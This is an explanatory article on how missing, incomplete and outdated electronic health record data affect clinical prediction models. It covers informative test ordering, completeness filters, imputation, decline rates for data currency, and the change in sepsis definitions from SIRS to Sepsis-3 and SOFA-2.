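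Without such a link, researchers may be unable to tell whether care was not given or just not recorded. In *From Manual Search to Artificial Intelligence*, a study of patients' paths through care, 29.7% of diagnosed patients had no recorded prescription for their condition. Some may have gone untreated, and others may have received a prescription that is missing from the database.

### Test orders as information about the patient

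If doctors order a test because they are worried about a patient, the order itself is evidence about the patient. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how strong this evidence is in *Biases in electronic health record data*, using 272 types of laboratory test and the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals within one year. They checked whether the records showed each patient as alive three years later.

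Of the patients who had a white blood cell count, 92.9% survived, compared with 95.0% of all patients. This implies a survival rate of about 96.1% for those without the test. Age explains part of the difference, but after adjustment for age, sex and race, patients who had the test still had 45% higher odds of death than those without it.

The hour of the test was even more predictive of survival. Patients with a normal count at 4 am had a survival rate of 85.4%. Patients tested at 4 pm had higher survival rates even when their count was abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%), presumably because doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless someone is seriously ill.

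Having an order on record, regardless of the result, was associated with whether patients survived for 233 of the 272 tests. For 211 of these, patients with an order were more likely to die. For the other 22, which include cholesterol and a prostate cancer marker, they were less likely to die, because doctors at these hospitals typically order such tests at routine check-ups. A missing test can therefore indicate a lower or higher risk of death, depending on the test.

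Agniel and colleagues also compared models that used a test's timing with models that used its result. Timing predicted survival better for 118 of the 174 tests where either helped (68%). That comparison used pairs of consecutive tests, so the models could also use the interval between them, which was often the best single predictor. With only one test per patient, the numerical result was the best single predictor for 106 of 248 tests and the hour of the day for 104.

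The models were deliberately simple, each using one type of test, so this doesn't mean that a full clinical model could do without laboratory values. For 60% of tests in the paired comparison, the best model used both timing and results.

Researchers who overlook patterns in test ordering can mistake them for biological effects. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes studies of critically ill patients that found a daily rhythm in blood glucose and attributed it to the body clock. Later work showed that at least part of the rhythm arose because staff measured sicker patients more often.

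### Why selecting complete records changes the population

The Columbia researchers had found in 5,000 anaesthesia patients that stricter rules for completeness selected sicker people. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) measured this relationship in 10,000 patients, using the four most common classes of a scale on which anaesthetists rate patients' health before an operation. An anaesthetist examines the patient and consults outside sources, so the rating depends much less on how full the hospital's record is.

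In the year before their operation, patients in the sickest class had laboratory results on about 5 times as many days as those in the healthiest, and medication orders on nearly 7 times as many. These ratios are adjusted for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and type of admission. Patients can also have full records for reasons other than illness. Those with pregnancy-related diagnoses averaged 6.3 days with laboratory results, compared with 5.2 for patients with circulatory disease.

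In an invented example, a developer keeps only the complete records from a dataset of 10,000 patients. Of these patients, 2,000 are severely ill and have a 10% risk of death, while the other 8,000 have a 1% risk. Records are complete for 60% of the severely ill and 15% of the others, which leaves 1,200 patients from each group. The severely ill now make up half of the dataset instead of a fifth, and the death rate rises from 2.8% to 5.5%.

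Whether this damages a model depends on its inputs. If they include severity, and completeness depends on nothing else that affects the outcome, the model can still learn the right risk for each group. If they leave out severity, the model will predict about twice the true risk for the average patient. Testing it only on complete records would not expose the problem, because the death rate in those records is also 5.5%.

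Such rules select for age and sex as well as sickness. Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*, applied every combination of 16 completeness filters to the records of 12 million patients. Most filters selected people who were older and more likely to be female, according to a separate insurance database with 7 million members. That database also showed that filters can remove many people whose data are complete. For example, a filter that requires a prescription removes a healthy person who has none, even though nothing is missing from their record.

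Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, applied 19 filters, one at a time, to four databases. At Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, requiring a medication record kept 33% of patients and requiring six years of observation kept 18%. Sixteen of the 19 filters removed Black patients at a significantly higher rate than White patients. The filters affected patients of unknown race most, so the comparison between known groups leaves out many of the people removed.

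The number of patients who pass a filter may also depend more on how the database records data than on the patients themselves. In All of Us, an American research programme, 99.7% of participants had an outpatient visit on record, but only 1.8% had an observation period of at least a week. That low figure probably reflects how the database fills in the observation period field.

### Deletion, imputation and missingness indicators

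Developers have three main ways to handle gaps. The simplest is to delete every record that has one. If values are missing completely at random, this only reduces the sample size, although with 20 variables that are each 95% complete it could remove nearly two-thirds of the records. If values are not missing completely at random, deletion also changes the population in the ways described above.

Deletion also doesn't help when a new patient has a missing value. *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models* tested PREDICT, an established tool for breast cancer that requires certain inputs. It could give no estimate for about a quarter of the patients in one group.

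Imputation replaces a missing value with an estimate, such as the median or a prediction from the patient's other values. In the cholesterol example, filling the gaps to match the tested patients gives a 60% share of high cholesterol, which is correct in version 1 but 25 percentage points too high in version 2. Deleting the untested patients gives the same 60%, so imputation does not prevent errors when whether a value is missing depends on the value itself.

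A single estimate also hides its own uncertainty. In multiple imputation, which *Developing clinical prediction models* describes as the usual recommendation, the developer creates several copies of the dataset with different plausible values in the gaps. The developer analyses each copy and averages the results. The variance of that average is

T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

where m is the number of copies, W is the average variance within a copy, and B is the variance of the estimates between copies. Suppose that five copies give 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 for the effect of a risk factor, each with a standard error of 0.10. Then W is 0.010, B is 0.00625 and T is 0.0175. The combined estimate is 0.50 with a standard error of 0.13, and the increase from 0.10 represents the uncertainty from the gaps. Multiple imputation normally assumes that the values are missing at random, which is more plausible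 if the imputation uses variables that explain the gaps.

A prediction model needs an imputation method that also works in the clinic. *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* points out that values can be missing during development, validation and deployment. Imputation that uses the outcome can help during development, but it can't be used for a new patient, whose outcome is unknown. Developers should also calculate fill-in values from the training data alone, so that no information leaks from the test data. *A machine learning-based risk prediction model for early preterm birth* filled gaps with medians from its training set, but about 49% of values were missing for each of the cholesterol-related markers, and a model can learn little from a column when half of it is filled with the same number.

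Missingness indicators are extra inputs that are 1 if a value is missing and 0 if it is present. They let a model use the pattern of missing values as information. *Preserving Informative Presence* tested them on a hospital early-warning score. A model with five vital signs and age had an AUC of 0.831. Adding whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests, but not the results, raised the AUC to 0.849.

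The same study found that filling gaps with normal values worked better than using averages or multiple imputation. This makes sense if doctors skip tests mainly when they expect a normal result. The average comes from patients whom doctors were worried about enough to test, so using it makes untested patients look sicker than they are.

A model can still learn from the gaps when missing-data indicators are left out. If every missing value is replaced with 187.3, for example, the model can learn that 187.3 means "not tested". More sophisticated imputation can leave traces too. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* used a separate model to fill in laboratory values, but information about which tests doctors had ordered remained partly accessible to its prediction model.

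### What happens when ordering habits change

A model that relies on which tests were ordered depends on doctors' habits, which change over time. Suppose a hospital measures lactate, a marker of poor oxygen supply to tissues, only in the 10% of patients whom doctors suspect of having a severe infection. Of the tested patients, 20% deteriorate, compared with 2% of the others, so the overall rate is 3.8%. A model that predicts deterioration using only whether lactate was measured has an AUC of 0.72.

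The hospital then adds lactate to the standard blood tests for everyone. The patients haven't changed, but the indicator is now the same for all of them, so its AUC falls to 0.50 and the model predicts a 20% risk for everyone, although their average risk is still 3.8%. If a shortage stopped all lactate tests for the same patients instead, the model would predict a 2% risk for everyone, including those whom doctors suspect of having an infection.

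The model can also change the ordering habits it depends on. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* describes the concern that doctors may order differently if they know that an order raises the risk score. The model may also only repeat what doctors already suspect. An alert about sepsis is of little use if it follows from their own decision to test for it.

Models with indicators therefore need regular monitoring and updates, and developers should test them on data from later years and other hospitals before release. Such testing is uncommon in some fields. None of the ten studies reviewed in *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* trained a model on earlier years and tested it on later ones. The review still recommends using indicators together with imputation and reporting how often each variable is missing.

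### Data that arrive after the prediction

Researchers usually extract hospital data long after the patients have gone home, when most of the fields are full. A model in use has only what staff have entered by the time of the prediction. For a prediction at time t, the relevant measure is

availability at t = values entered by time t ÷ values needed

Diagnosis codes for billing can be nearly complete in the extracted data but mostly missing when a model makes its prediction, because hospitals often finalise them after discharge. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 admissions have a code when researchers extract the data, but only 50 had one 24 hours after the patient arrived. Completeness is 98% at extraction, but availability is 5% for a model that makes its prediction at 24 hours.

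Dates in the record can hide the problem. Suppose a patient is admitted on 1 March and the model makes its prediction on 2 March. On 12 March, after the patient has gone home, a coder adds sepsis to the bill, and the software files it under the date of admission. A developer who keeps only data dated before 2 March will include that code. The model then learns from a diagnosis that doctors may not have made by 2 March, and it scores well in testing because the test data contain the same codes. In the clinic, the field is empty for nearly every patient, and the model treats the gap as "no sepsis".

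Laboratory data can have the same fault. Blood cultures take several days to confirm an infection, but a database may list the result under the time the nurse took the sample. Developers need to know when staff could first see each value. If the dataset doesn't record this, they can leave the variable out or assume a realistic delay. They can also run the finished model on live records, without showing doctors its predictions, to check which inputs are available when it makes a prediction.

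Diagnosis codes are still an incomplete record of disease even after they arrive. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* explains that whether a patient gets a sepsis code can depend on the severity of the illness and the cost of treatment. Patients who receive albumin, an expensive infusion, are more likely to get the code than those who receive a cheaper fluid. Among patients on the cheaper fluid, perhaps only the most severe cases get the code, so comparing only patients with the code makes albumin look more effective than it is.

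### A practical assessment from 2026

*A Practical Approach to Assessing the Completeness of Electronic Health Records* (Lim, An and colleagues, 2026) assessed the database of Gil Medical Center, a South Korean university hospital. The database covers 1,798,153 patients from 2005 to 2023 and has about 1.68 billion rows in OMOP, a common format for health records. The assessment had three parts.

The structural part checked which of the format's 39 tables existed and contained data. Five were unavailable, including both tables for doctors' free-text notes, and another seven were empty. Counting empty cells would have missed the unavailable tables, because they have no cells. An empty table doesn't always mean that information is missing. The table for periods of constant drug dosage was probably empty because nobody had run the program that calculates it from the prescriptions, which were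 in the database.

In the rule-based part, automated queries searched for empty cells and entries with special characters. Each result is the share of values that were flagged, so lower is better.

| Field | Flagged | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Reason why a link between two codes is invalid | 100% | The link is still valid, so nothing is missing |
| Version of a code list | 30.6% | Missing for 38 of 124 lists |
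| Text value of an observation | 23.8% | Missing, according to Lim and colleagues |
| Unit of a measurement | 4.0% | Mainly special characters |
| Cause of death | 0.3% | Flagged for 117 of 34,330 deaths |

Lim and colleagues use the field in the first row to argue that nobody can interpret such results without knowing what each field means. This also applies to their figure of 23.8%. OMOP has separate columns for numerical and coded observations, so some of the empty text cells may belong to observations with a value in another column.

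Further rules checked for sudden changes over time. For 1,059 drug codes, the monthly number of patients changed by 100% at some point, which could mean that the hospital stopped recording the drug or that doctors stopped prescribing it.

The third part described which patients the database covers. It records outpatient visits for 80.4% of patients but intensive care for only 2.6%, which limits the data available for training an intensive care model. Ethnicity has no usable value for any patient, because the field is meant to distinguish Hispanic from non-Hispanic Americans.

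The study didn't compare the database with an outside source, so it can't show which events are missing altogether. The 0.3% figure for cause of death covers only deaths the hospital knows about. These deaths amount to 1.9% of patients over 19 years, which suggests that many deaths outside the hospital never reached the database. If everyone else were labelled a survivor, a model would learn from wrong labels, even though the table of deaths has almost no gaps.

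## Currency: how fast hospital order data lose their value

A database with every field filled in can still describe how doctors worked years ago. The newest ECGs in PTB-XL are about 30 years old, and the dataset's currency score of 0.36 depends on an assumed rate of decline. Experiments with hospital orders show how to measure such a rate. An order is a doctor's instruction for a test, scan, drug or other care, so order records reflect medical habits.

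### Predicting the orders of 2013

Chen, Goldstein and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamically Evolving Clinical Practices and Implications for Predicting Medical Decisions*, built a program that suggests orders for newly admitted patients at Stanford University Hospital, much as an online shop suggests items that other customers also bought. They counted how often each pair of items, such as a diagnosis and a drug, appeared in the same patient's record within 24 hours. For each of about 26,000 admissions in 2013, the program ranked 1,270 possible orders by how strongly past records linked them to the items from the patient's first four hours. The researchers then compared the ranking with what doctors ordered over the next 24 hours.

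They repeated the test with training data from different years.

| Training data | Precision | Weighted recall | AUC | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 29.8% | 2.4% | 0.888 | 10,727 |
| 2012 | 36.8% | 13.4% | 0.922 | 12,503 |
| 2011–2012 | 36.1% | 12.9% | 0.921 | 21,901 |
| 2009–2012 | 35.4% | 12.2% | 0.919 | 34,812 |
| 2013 | 38.0% | 16.5% | 0.924 | 11,278 |

Precision is the share of the program's top ten suggestions that doctors then ordered. Weighted recall is the share of the doctors' orders that appeared in the top ten, with rare orders counting for more.

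The 2012 data gave better results than the 2009 data on every measure, with by far the largest gain in weighted recall. Adding the three older years to 2012 nearly tripled the number of patients but made the predictions slightly worse. The 2013 row shows roughly how well the method performs with data from the same year. Its scores may be slightly too high, because the training and test groups together are larger than the 19,523 patients the hospital treated that year, so some patients were probably in both.

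In a follow-up published in 2017, the Stanford team gave the old data a bigger advantage in quantity by comparing one month of data from 2012 with all twelve months of 2009. They again used the data to predict orders in 2013. They also tested the hospital's order sets, which are lists of standard orders that experts write for common situations.

| Source of the suggestions | AUC | Precision | Recall |
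|---|---|---|---|
| One month of 2012 | 0.91 | 27% | 52% |
| Twelve months of 2009 | 0.88 | 22% | 43% |
| Order sets written by experts | 0.81 | 16% | 35% |

The percentages aren't comparable with those in the first experiment, but the direction is the same. One month of recent data predicted doctors' orders better than a year of data from three years earlier. But the 2009 data still predicted those orders better than the hospital's own order sets did.

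None of these scores measures whether the orders were good for patients. Chen and colleagues point out that common behaviour isn't necessarily correct. A program trained on last month's records will reproduce clinicians' bad habits as well as their good ones.

### What a half-life of four months means

Using all the data from 2009 to 2012 was no better than using 2012 alone, unless the team gave older records less weight. The weighting that helped had a half-life of about four months:

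weight = 2^(−age ÷ 4 months)

A record that is four months old counts half as much as a new one. After one year it counts 1/8 as much, after two years 1/64 and after three years 1/512. If patients arrive at a steady rate, the most recent of the four years receives 87.5% of the total weight and the oldest about 0.2%. The weighted version therefore uses all four years of data but relies mainly on the last few months.

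The four-month half-life describes how much an old record adds when newer ones are available, not how fast a model loses accuracy. In the first experiment, the 2012 data were on average a year old during the 2013 test, yet precision was 36.8%, compared with 38.0% for data from 2013 itself. A busy hospital has plenty of newer records, so it has little reason to use records that reflect old practice.

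### Stable and unstable diagnoses

The hospital's habits didn't all change at the same speed. For each common diagnosis, Chen and colleagues ranked the 1,270 orders by how closely they were associated with it, once with data from 2009 and once with data from 2012. They compared the two lists using rank-biased overlap,

RBO = Σₖ (1 − p) × pᵏ⁻¹ × Aₖ

where Aₖ is the share of the top k orders that the two lists have in common. They set p at 0.98, and since the weights shrink as k grows, agreement near the top of the lists matters most. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0.

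| Reason for admission | Overlap between 2009 and 2012 |
|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 0.67 |
| Severe obesity | 0.63 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.58 |
| Heart failure | 0.40 |
| Pneumonia | 0.35 |
| Joint pain | 0.29 |

Chemotherapy follows a protocol, and eight of its top ten orders were the same in both years. Orders for pneumonia changed partly because of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when the leading orders included flu tests, isolation and the antiviral drug oseltamivir. By 2012, antibiotics had replaced them. For joint pain, orders shifted from arthritis tests to strong painkillers and the laxatives that patients taking them need. Orthopaedic consultations also became more prominent, which suggests that patients who had once gone to surgical teams were now under other doctors.

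As the last example shows, orders can change without a change in medical opinion. The hospital also replaced one panel of tests for respiratory viruses with another, which counts as a different order but serves the same purpose. Changes in how staff code diagnoses can move patients from one group to another. About a third of the staff who placed orders left each year. Because the data come from a single hospital, a few influential doctors could also shift the pattern of orders.

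Chance may also explain part of a low score. Some diagnoses had as few as 36 entries in a year, too few to rank hundreds of orders reliably, so two lists could differ even if nobody had changed their practice. Comparing two random halves of the same year would show how much overlap to expect when practice hasn't changed.

Still, orders tended to be more predictable for diagnoses where they were more stable. Across the diagnoses, the overlap score correlated at 0.63 with the weighted recall of the 2013 predictions. A single rate of decline for the whole hospital would overstate the decline for chemotherapy and understate it for joint pain.

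### Four formulas for currency

Becker and colleagues include four metrics called currency in Metric Hub, all originally published between 1998 and 2012. The decision tree selects one based on whether the data have an expiry date and the likely shape of the decline.

Suppose a value has a lifetime of five years. The table shows its score under each formula at two years and at six years, where a is the value's age and T is its lifetime.

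| Formula | Calculation | Other settings | At 2 years | At 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballou | max(0, 1 − a/T)ˢ | T = 5 years, s = 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Ballou | max(0, 1 − a/T)ˢ | T = 5 years, s = 2 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Li | max(0, (1 − a/T) × e⁻ⱽ) | T = 5 years, V = 0.5 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Hinrichs | 1 ÷ (U × a + 1) | U = 0.2 updates per year | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Heinrich | e^(−λa) | λ = 0.2 per year | 0.67 | 0.30 |

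**Ballou's formula** assumes that a value has a fixed expiry date and is worth nothing afterwards. The exponent *s* controls how steeply the score falls before then. With *s* = 1, the formula fits a record that a patient is pregnant. If staff make the entry at a random point in a 40-week pregnancy, the chance that the patient is still pregnant *a* weeks later is 1 − *a*/40. For most other variables, the data don't determine *s*, and changing it from 1 to 2 lowers the score in the example from 0.60 to 0.36.

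Li's formula multiplies the simplest version of Ballou's by a penalty for volatility, V, the likelihood that the value will change. Calculating V requires the full history of updates, but hospital databases often overwrite old entries. The formula also penalises fresh data, so with V = 0.5, a value recorded a moment ago scores only 0.61.

Hinrichs's metric sets no expiry date for a value, and U is how often the value needs updating. The score drops quickly at first and then more and more slowly, which suits data where some values change soon and others hardly ever do. The metric card calls U the "mean attribute update time", but the formula only makes sense if U is a frequency. A developer who entered 5 years instead of 0.2 updates per year would get a score of 0.09 instead of 0.71. The same mistake would give the worst scores to values that rarely change.

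Heinrich's score is the probability that a value is still valid, assuming that its risk of becoming invalid is the same every year. A patient's address roughly fits this assumption, at least for people who are equally likely to move in any year. The formula has no lifetime parameter, so the example treats five years as the average time until a value becomes invalid, which makes λ 1/5. If five years were the half-life instead, λ would be 0.139 and the score 0.76.

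The same value can therefore score anywhere from 0.36 to 0.76, even when people agree on its age and appear to agree on its lifetime. Reports of a currency score should include the name of the formula and all its settings.

All four formulas also assume that data only lose value as they age. The 2009 pneumonia records are a counterexample. They were a poor guide to an ordinary year such as 2013, but in another flu pandemic they might be more useful than the 2012 records.

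### Reconstructing the score of PTB-XL

Becker and colleagues used Heinrich's formula for PTB-XL, with a decline rate of 10⁻⁹. They give no unit for the rate, although their own metric card warns that the result depends on whether age is in seconds, hours or days. The score makes it possible to work backwards:

age = −ln(0.36) ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 1.02 × 10⁹

In seconds, that is about 32.4 years. Allowing for the rounding of 0.36, it could be anything from 31.9 to 32.8 years.

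An age of 32.4 years agrees with the recording dates. Wagner and colleagues report that clinics made the recordings between October 1989 and June 1996. The midpoint is early 1993, and 32.4 years later is the middle of 2025, a few months before the Metric Hub paper appeared. The match can't be exact, because PTB-XL shifts each patient's recording dates by a random amount to protect privacy, and the recordings may not be evenly spread. But no other common unit comes close. With age in days, the same rate would give a score of 0.99999.

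A rate of 10⁻⁹ per second means a half-life of ln(2) ÷ 10⁻⁹ seconds, or about 22 years. The rate looks like a round number picked for convenience rather than a measurement. With the four-month half-life from Stanford, the ECGs would be 97 half-lives old and their score would be about 6 × 10⁻³⁰, or effectively zero.

Neither result is a sound judgment of PTB-XL. The four-month figure comes from doctors' ordering habits, which change much faster than the electrical signs of a heart attack. The 22-year figure is hard to interpret because an ECG can be current in two senses. The probability that an ECG from 1993 still shows the state of that patient's heart is far below 0.36 for most patients. The probability that it is still a valid example of what a heart attack looks like may be close to 1, and this matters more for a model that reads ECGs.

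### Estimating a decline rate

Developers can estimate the rate from the effect of age on a model:

1. They choose one recent test period and keep it fixed.
2. They train the same type of model on successive earlier periods, using the same number of patients from each.
3. They plot the model's score on the test period against the age of its training data.
4. They fit a curve. If the decline is exponential, two periods are enough for a rough estimate:

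λ = ln(score with newer data ÷ score with older data) ÷ difference in age

The published Stanford results come close to this design because the 2009 and 2012 training groups are similar in size and three years apart. The next table applies the formula to these results, using only the part of the AUC above 0.5, the value for guessing.

| Measure | 2012 data | 2009 data | Decline rate per year | Half-life |
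|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC above 0.5 | 0.422 | 0.388 | 0.028 | 25 years |
| Precision | 36.8% | 29.8% | 0.070 | 10 years |
| Weighted recall | 13.4% | 2.4% | 0.57 | 1.2 years |

The half-life varies by a factor of 20 across the rows, even though the hospital, patients and program are the same in each. AUC barely changes because it covers the whole ranking of 1,270 orders, most of which a given patient would not need in any year. Weighted recall gives the most weight to rarer, more specific orders, and practice apparently changed fastest for these. A developer needs recent data to suggest such orders but can use older data if the aim is only to separate likely orders from unlikely ones.

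These estimates are rough because two periods are too few to show whether the decline is exponential, and the pandemic made 2009 an unusual starting point. More training periods would help with both problems.

How fast a dataset loses its value therefore depends on the task it is used for. PTB-XL's recordings could train one model to recognise a heart attack and, if linked to treatment records, another to predict how doctors will treat it. The second model would go out of date much sooner, because the treatment of heart attacks has changed a great deal since the early 1990s. The setting matters too. *Determinants of frequency and longevity of hospital encounters' data use* (2010), a study of how long clinicians keep consulting documents, notes that emergency medicine has treated data as old after three days. It argues that a document's useful life depends on its type, the place of care and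 the patient's condition.

PTB-XL is poorly suited to the procedure. It has no recent recordings to test on, so a developer would have to use ECGs from another collection, with different clinics, devices and labelling rules. Any of those differences, rather than the passage of time, could then lower the score. The shifted dates also make it harder to sort the training recordings by year.

### Tests on later years

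Developers often divide patients at random into a training group and a test group. If the data cover 2009 to 2012, both groups contain patients from all four years, so the test does not measure how well the model predicts outcomes for later patients. Chen and colleagues note that their earlier work had this weakness. Temporal validation, which tests the model on data from a later period, is closer to real use, where every patient arrives after training has ended.

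Like the Stanford experiments, *Enhancing Antidiabetic Drug Selection Using Transformers* (2025) found an advantage for newer data. Its model, which predicts which diabetes drugs doctors will prescribe, had an average AUC of 0.988 and was more accurate when trained on the last five years of prescriptions than on the last ten. The paper says the likely reason is that new drugs had come onto the market. A model that gives every year equal weight learns outdated prescribing patterns.

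Older data did no such harm in *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning* (2024). The researchers trained models on 1 to 24 months of data and tested them all on the following 12 months, starting in February 2019. The table gives the relative difference in AUC between training on shorter periods and training on the full 24 months.

| Comparison | Planned admissions | Emergency admissions |
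|---|---|---|
| 1 month and 24 months | 8% | 5% |
| 12 months and 24 months | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The second year of data barely improved the model, whereas older years slightly reduced the accuracy of the Stanford predictions. This may be because signs that a patient is ready to go home change less than the choice of drugs. The test year also ended in January 2020, just before the covid-19 pandemic disrupted hospitals, and the data from 2017 and 2018 might have been much less useful a few months later.

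Lengthening the training period in this way increases both the amount of training data and its age. The researchers therefore ran a second series of tests that kept the amount the same and varied only the age. Only the second design can show how fast the data lose value. *Assessment of Time-Series Machine Learning Methods for Forecasting Hospital Discharge Volume* (2018) used only the first kind of comparison for this question, with training periods of one to five years before each target year. Its stated aim was to find out how much history a hospital needs before it can use such a model.

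Instead of choosing a decline rate, developers can also use a sliding window, which drops the oldest records as new ones arrive. This is a crude form of weighting, in which a record counts fully until a cut-off date and then not at all. *Dynamic prediction of hospital admission with medical claim data* (2019) applied a sliding window to insurance claims that arrive monthly. The model used only the last several windows, predicted admissions well and needed less computer memory than one trained on the full history.

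A trained model also ages. *Consideration for Assessing Data/Models/Tools Expiration Supporting Drug Development and Clinical Decision Making* (2025) considers the expiry of models and decision tools as well as data. If a hospital retrains a model once a year, the newest training records are a year old by the next update, and a currency score calculated on the day of training would be out of date.

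### Recent cases or more cases

Discarding old data does little harm to an estimate when the condition is common, but a lot when it is rare. Suppose doctors now give a drug to 50% of patients with a disease, up from 40% three years ago. A developer wants to estimate the current rate and has three old cases for every recent one. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of three approaches, in percentage points.

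| Approach | Rare disease: 25 recent and 75 old cases | Common disease: 2,500 recent and 7,500 old cases |
|---|---|---|
| Recent cases only | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| All cases, equal weight | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| All cases, best weight for old ones | 7.5 | 1.0 |

For the common disease, the recent cases are enough for a precise estimate, so adding the old ones only biases it towards the outdated 40%. For the rare disease, 25 cases leave so much random error that adding outdated ones improves the estimate. The best weight for an old case is about 1/4 in the rare disease and about 1/300 in the common one, although the cases are equally old and practice has changed by the same amount.

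The four-month half-life from Stanford is therefore a poor default for smaller hospitals or rare conditions. The first experiment left out items that appeared fewer than 256 times in the whole dataset, and its comparison of diagnoses left out those with fewer than 36 entries a year. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of common practice, but they remove the cases where old data would be most valuable.

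Weighting cases with a half-life that short also greatly reduces the effective number of cases, which is (Σw)² ÷ Σw², where w is the weight of each case. With four years of data and equal numbers of patients each month, a four-month half-life leaves the equivalent of about 11.6 months of data. A disease with 100 patients a month would still have more than 1,100 effective cases, but one with a single patient a month would have fewer than 12.

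Older data contain no examples of a product that is new to the market. The diabetes model failed to reach its target accuracy for one such product, a copy of insulin lispro launched in 2020. The data contained 59 prescriptions for it whether the training period was two years or ten, so extending the period only reduced its share of the data from 0.23% to 0.03%. Giving recent years more weight would restore its share, but there would still be only 59 examples to learn from.

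A more selective approach is to reduce the weight of older records at a different rate for each relationship in the model. A low potassium level is a reason to order potassium in any year, while the preferred antibiotic for pneumonia may change within months. A model could learn the first relationship from the whole archive and the second mainly from recent records. The developer would have to estimate a rate for each relationship, and a rare disease may have too few cases per year to do this.

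## Labels made obsolete by new definitions: sepsis and diagnosis codes

Doctors' ordering habits change gradually, but an official definition changes on a known date. Labels that follow the old definition can then expire overnight.

### Sepsis before and after February 2016

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. No test can confirm it, so a patient's label depends on the criteria experts agreed on. From 1991, doctors diagnosed sepsis if a patient had an infection and at least two of four signs of inflammation, the SIRS criteria. A 2001 revision, now called Sepsis-2, added diagnostic signs but changed little else. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, February 2016) replaced the SIRS rule. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which grades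 each of six organ systems from 0 to 4.

The table applies both rules to an invented patient with a urinary infection, using SOFA cut-offs listed in *Acute kidney injury and length of ICU stay in diabetic ketoacidosis*.

| Measurement | Value | SIRS criterion | SOFA points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 37.6 °C | Not met (above 38 or below 36) | not used |
| Heart rate | 84 per minute | Not met (above 90) | not used |
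| Breathing rate | 22 per minute | Met (above 20) | not used |
| White blood cells | 11,000 per mm³ | Not met (above 12,000 or below 4,000) | not used |
| Platelets, which help blood to clot | 130 × 10⁹ per litre | not used | 1 |
| Creatinine, a marker of kidney function | 2.1 mg/dL | not used | 2 |
| Other organ measurements | normal | not used | 0 |
| **Label** | | **No sepsis (1 of 4)** | **Sepsis (3 points)** |

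This patient would have been labelled "no sepsis" in January 2016 and "sepsis" in March. A young adult with flu, a temperature of 38.6 °C, a pulse of 105 and healthy organs would have been labelled "sepsis" in January and "no sepsis" in March.

The new label also depends on the patient's medical history, because Sepsis-3 counts the rise from the patient's usual SOFA score. Doctors assume that score is zero unless they know of earlier organ disease. If this patient's creatinine had been 2.1 for years, the rise would be only one point and the label would be "no sepsis". In a dataset without the earlier records, the patient would be wrongly labeled as having sepsis.

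Singer and colleagues dropped the SIRS rule because many hospital patients meet it without ever developing an infection. The rule also missed one in eight intensive care patients in Australia and New Zealand who had an infection and new organ failure. *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score* found that 92% of the patients who died within 28 days met the SIRS rule, but so did 59% of those who survived.

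SOFA predicted hospital deaths among infected intensive care patients better than SIRS did, with an AUC of 0.74 compared with 0.64. Outside intensive care the difference was small (0.79 and 0.76). These results support the new criteria as a guide to risk. But because sepsis has no reference standard, they can't show that Sepsis-3 labels are more accurate, so older labels are out of date but not necessarily wrong.

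### The same patients under both definitions

*Accuracy of the Identification and Prognosis Prediction of SOFA-Based Sepsis-3* applied both definitions to the same patients in an emergency department, and *Epidemiology of sepsis and septic shock in intensive care units* did the same in 22 intensive care units.

| | Emergency department | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a confirmed or suspected infection | 481 | 618 |
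| Sepsis under both definitions | 259 | 501 |
| Sepsis under Sepsis-2 only | 29 | 29 |
| Sepsis under Sepsis-3 only | 80 | 68 |
| Sepsis under neither | 113 | 20 |
| Share whose label differs | 22.7% | 15.7% |

The old definition, Sepsis-2, was open to interpretation. In the intensive care study, 592 patients met the SIRS criteria but only 530 counted as Sepsis-2 cases, so the researchers evidently required more than the SIRS criteria.

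Summary figures can hide the change in labels. In the emergency department, 28.5% of patients who met the Sepsis-2 definition died, compared with 28.6% of those who met the Sepsis-3 definition, although more than a fifth of all labels differed between the two definitions.

A new definition can also change the recorded death rate without any change in patients' outcomes. *Different patient case mix by applying the 2003 SCCM/ESICM/ACCP/ATS/SIS sepsis definitions* applied the two older definitions to 742 surgical patients. The number with septic shock, the most severe form, rose from 162 to 205, and the death rate in that group fell from 27% to 22%. A hospital that switched definitions from one year to the next could mistake such a fall for better treatment.

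### Changes up to 2026

Sepsis-3, from 2016, is still the current definition for adults. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Sepsis Definitions* lists it alongside newer criteria for children, published in January 2024. These replaced a SIRS-based rule with the Phoenix score, which covers breathing, circulation, clotting and the nervous system. According to ESICM's *The 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines have just been released* (2026), the latest treatment guidelines for children have also adopted a new definition.

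In October 2025, experts released SOFA-2, a revised version of the score used to define sepsis in adults. It adjusts urine output for body weight and gives fewer points for low doses of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. It also accepts pulse oximeter readings as a substitute for arterial oxygen measurements, despite their skin-tone bias.

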